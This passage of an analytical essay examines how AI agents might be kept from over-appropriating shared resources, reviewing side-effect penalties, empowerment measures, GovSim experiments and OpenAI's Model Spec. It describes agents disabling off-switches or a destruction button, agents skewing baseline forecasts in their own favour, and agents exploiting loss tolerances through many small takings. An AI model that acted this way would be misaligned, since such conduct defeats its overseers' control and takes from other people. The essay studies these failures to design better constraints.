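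The formula penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Disabling its off-switch counts as a gain, because the agent can go on pursuing all its goals instead of being shut down. Versions of the method that penalised only losses let the agent disable the switch.

This difference matters for a mining agent because both methods measure what the agent itself can do. Suppose it surrounds an asteroid with machines that keep everyone else away but leaves the rock as it was. If the agent has lost no options, relative reachability would give it no penalty, even though other people have lost the asteroid. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the agent if controlling the asteroid helped it with its extra goals, so it comes closer to limiting the agent's power than to making sure that enough is left for others.

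Even as a limit on power, the penalty weakens as the agent grows, because the formula divides each gain in the agent's total attainable score by the total before the gain. If an asteroid raises the total from 10 to 15, the penalty is λ × 5/10. If the next one raises it from 15 to 20, the penalty is only λ × 5/15.

Somebody also has to choose the weight λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. These guarantees are useful for an agent that makes many small mistakes, but less reassuring if a single bad outcome could deprive everybody of drinking water.

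### Counting what other people can do

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) again considered only what the acting agent could do later. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, counted the prospects of others. Their agent has a set of guesses V about how well others will do from any state, each with a probability P(V). When it finishes its task in state s′, it gets an extra reward with weight α. They tried several versions, including these three:

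| Extra reward, before weighting | What the agent aims at |
|---|---|
| Σ P(V) · V(s′) | The best average result for others |
| The lowest V(s′) | The best result in the worst case |
| Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | No loss for others compared with the starting state s₀ |

In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others, who enter from different places. Under the average version of the rule, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. Under the no-loss version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

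The no-loss version is the closest of the three to Nozick's test. The agent gets no credit for making people better off than they were at the start, and it may harm someone if it then makes up for the harm, much as Nozick lets a taker compensate those he harms. But it uses the starting state as its baseline instead of Nozick's open use, and it is still a reward that the agent can trade against its own gains.

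Another experiment involved something like appropriation. Two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. They lost points for every step, so scores closer to zero were better.

| Weight on the other agent's score | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the other agent, it kept the key. With a little more weight, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and spared the other agent a loss of 90. But the second agent still scored 8 points less than when it went first. If we treat its score from going first as what it would get in a world without the first agent, even returning the key fails a strict version of the constraint. Two people who share a tool usually slow each other down a little, so a workable rule must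 tolerate small losses.

Alamdari and colleagues point out that their method may give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because the agent counts other people's prospects only when it finishes. A mining agent that always has another asteroid to mine, for example, might never take other people into account. They also leave open how an agent would get realistic estimates of other people's prospects. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, presents this concern for others as a way to respect people with different values.

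### Preserving human power

More recent work measures how much control people keep. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues its own goals nearby. The study measures the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its actions affect what happens next. If the bystander is equally likely to pick each of four moves, and they lead to four different places, it has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same place, it has none.

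The experiment used 400 small gridworlds, a hundred for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants in two ways. Depending on the assistant and its training, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96% when this assistant learned to work out the user's goal and help with it, and 27% when it learned to increase the user's own empowerment. The assistant's objective mattered more than its abilities, which is somewhat encouraging for efforts to build a restrained agent.

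Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the bystander had been losing out, its empowerment rose in 52% and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user achieved less, and a company that mines asteroids would probably also achieve less if its agents were restrained in this way.

Heitzig and Potham go further and propose an objective for agents that serve a whole population. (*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier statement of the approach, already lists fair and sustainable allocation of resources among its aims.) A person's power depends on how many different goals they could achieve, and how reliably. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of goals. For a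 group in which person h has I_h bits, total power is:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h)

A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose a hundred people have 1 bit of power each, and the agent could make one of them powerless and the other ninety-nine as powerful as it liked. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others makes up for the one person's loss if 2^ξ is at least the number of people. For a hundred people, ξ has to be at least about 6.6, and for everyone alive, about 33.

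The formula gives less protection against smaller losses. With ξ at 6.6 and a hundred equally powerful people, large enough gains for two or more people can outweigh one person's loss of a tenth of their goals. The side constraint would not allow the agent to make that trade.

The formula generally favours an equal split when the agent divides resources between two people, but it doesn't limit what the agent takes for its own use. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the agent might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. In one of their toy models, the agent would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would leave them with less power. An agent with this objective might mine every asteroid because cheap metal gives people more options. Their paper is theoretical,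 and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

### Baselines compared

The baselines in this work correspond roughly to positions in the debate about property, and each could go wrong in its own way.

| Baseline | Nearest view of property | How a mining agent could misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Others must have as much as they had before | It stops rival miners from landing, because they would change the starting state too |
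| The agent never acted | Nozick's test | It gives people cheap metal and later takes the benefit away |
| The agent skipped its latest action | Judging each taking on its own | It ignores what people lost through its earlier takings |

Krakovna and colleagues count it as a fault if an agent undoes its own good work, whereas Nozick's test permits this.

Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that moves at random, a baseline with no obvious counterpart in philosophy. In some of their layouts, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves it there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the bystander counts as disempowered by that baseline. On Nozick's view, the trained assistant hasn't worsened anyone's position, because the bystander would be just as stuck if the assistant didn't exist.

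None of these methods uses an equal share or a sufficiency line as the baseline. An agent could apply either more easily, because it wouldn't have to estimate what would have happened in its absence.

### Three hundred small takings

Since no agent can measure its effects exactly, any workable rule has to ignore very small losses. If the baseline also resets after every action, the agent can use this tolerance repeatedly. Suppose each act may take up to 1% of what remains. An agent that takes the full 1% once a day would leave only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) after 300 days, without ever breaking the rule.

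The stepwise penalty is harder to exploit because it applies to every loss the agent causes. But the agent weighs each penalty only against the gain from that act, so it will still take nearly everything if each gain outweighs its penalty.

The obvious repair is for the agent to use the stepwise comparison to work out the loss its latest act caused each claimant, then add this to a total that never resets. With a tolerance of 1% of the original stock, it would have to stop after its first act. Nozick's "historical shadow" has a similar effect. The agent would need a separate total for each claimant, because otherwise it could offset one person's loss with another's gain.

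### Ten agents and one river

Agents can cause harm together even if each keeps perfect accounts. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water, a town needs 40 of them, and ten agents with different principals each plan to take 10. Each agent assumes that the others will take nothing, calculates that 90 units will remain, and goes ahead. Together they take all 100. If they took turns and each checked the river before taking any water, the seventh agent would find only 40 units left and stop.

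Knowing one another's plans might not help. Suppose each agent can pump 15 units. Any nine of them can drain the river, so it will run dry whether or not the tenth joins in. No single agent's pumping then makes the town worse off, so all ten satisfy the constraint even though together they leave the town without water.

The agents could avoid this by applying the test to their combined takings. They may then take 60 units in total, which is 6 each. But they would need a shared register of who has taken what, with one quota for each principal, no matter how many copies of its agent are running. A designer who controls only one agent can't guarantee any of this.

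### Who works out the baseline?

The constraint depends on A_i(b, T), which has to be estimated because it describes a world that never existed. If the agent makes the estimate, it can favour itself without telling an outright lie. Suppose it has several reasonable forecasts of what each of the hundred people would have earned per year under open use, ranging from 5 to 11 units. By using the lowest forecast instead of the middle one of 8, the agent reduces what it owes them from 800 units a year to 500 and keeps the other 300.

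Heitzig and Potham mention a related risk in their own approach. Faults in how an agent learns its model of the world could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model and so lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. An agent rewarded in training for completing profitable takings may learn to believe forecasts that permit them, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

The agent can also change the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the seats seems harmless compared with inaction. Similarly, once people depend on an agent for a city's electricity, inaction would cause a blackout, and almost any terms the agent offers look generous by comparison. The baseline therefore has to be a world in which people never came to depend on the agent, which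 becomes harder to imagine each year.

An outside body could reduce both problems by fixing the baseline before the taking and revising it on a set schedule. The body would need good information, which might be available only to the agent. It could ask several agents with different principals for estimates, or use a generous fixed payment that doesn't depend on a forecast.

### Language models at a shared lake

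Language models can discuss fairness without any formula, so another approach is to test whether they restrain themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource that can run out. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. The agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The other two scenarios concern a pasture and pollution.

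If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the lake fills up again. If each catches 12, only 40 remain, and these grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tonnes, which grow to 40. That is less than the agents would catch in the third month, so an extra 2 tonnes each per month is enough to empty the lake within three months.

All but the most powerful models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best made it last to the end in fewer than 54% of its runs. These were models from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Communication between agents was key to success. In one variation, a newcomer disturbed an established group, which increased inequality and sometimes led to collapse.

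Telling the agents what would happen if everybody behaved as they did also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes the prompt, which states the most each agent could take, if all took the same amount, without the stock shrinking by next month. In the fishing example, that is 10 tonnes. The agents are free to take more, but the prompt closely resembles an equal-share test because it gives them a limit already calculated on the basis of equal shares.

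Later researchers have studied other institutions in shared-resource simulations, including elected leaders, penalties for overuse and reputations. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in GovSim can govern themselves by changing their own rules.

GovSim is a good test of whether agents can avoid ruining something they all need. Every agent loses if the fish run out, so each has a reason to hold back as long as the others do too. The mining agent has no such reason, because it can use up an asteroid and move on, and the people who lose out may not arrive for ten years. A closer test of the proviso would include claimants who can't yet fish, can't speak in the discussions and have nothing to offer in return. A model that left fish for them would be following something like the proviso, since it might share with the other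 four agents just to protect its own supply.

### A simpler ban

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats resources much more simply. In the text published in 2025, a section headed "No other objectives" limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions. The assistant may not adopt "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as a goal for itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes the section as a public commitment that the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

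To follow this ban, a model only has to check whether anyone instructed it to get the resource. It doesn't need to know who the claimants are or what they would have had otherwise. The ban also avoids the problem of the three hundred small takings, because even the first is forbidden if the model takes it for itself. And it applies to things with owners, such as rented computers, which the proviso mostly doesn't cover.

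But the ban concerns whom the resources are for, not how much is left. If a company tells its agent to mine every asteroid within reach, the agent isn't pursuing a goal of its own, so the ban permits it to take them all. The proviso might forbid this, but it would allow an agent to keep one small rock out of a million for itself.

Resources that an agent gathers to carry out its assigned task are a harder case. Omohundro's chess robot seeks more computing power only because its owner told it to win games. A designer could handle this case with a budget. The principal might allow the agent ten diggers and fifty asteroids for a job, and require it to return whatever it hasn't used and ask before exceeding those limits.

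A budget set by the principal doesn't protect other people if the principal wants everything. A law or treaty has to cap the principal's total, and the agent would then refuse any budget that exceeded the cap. This would leave the hard questions about baselines and claimants to people, who could debate them in public before any machine was launched.

Breaches of a budget would be easy to detect. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A similar test could give an agent a budget of fifty asteroids and a good reason to take a fifty-first, and the tester would only have to count how many it took.
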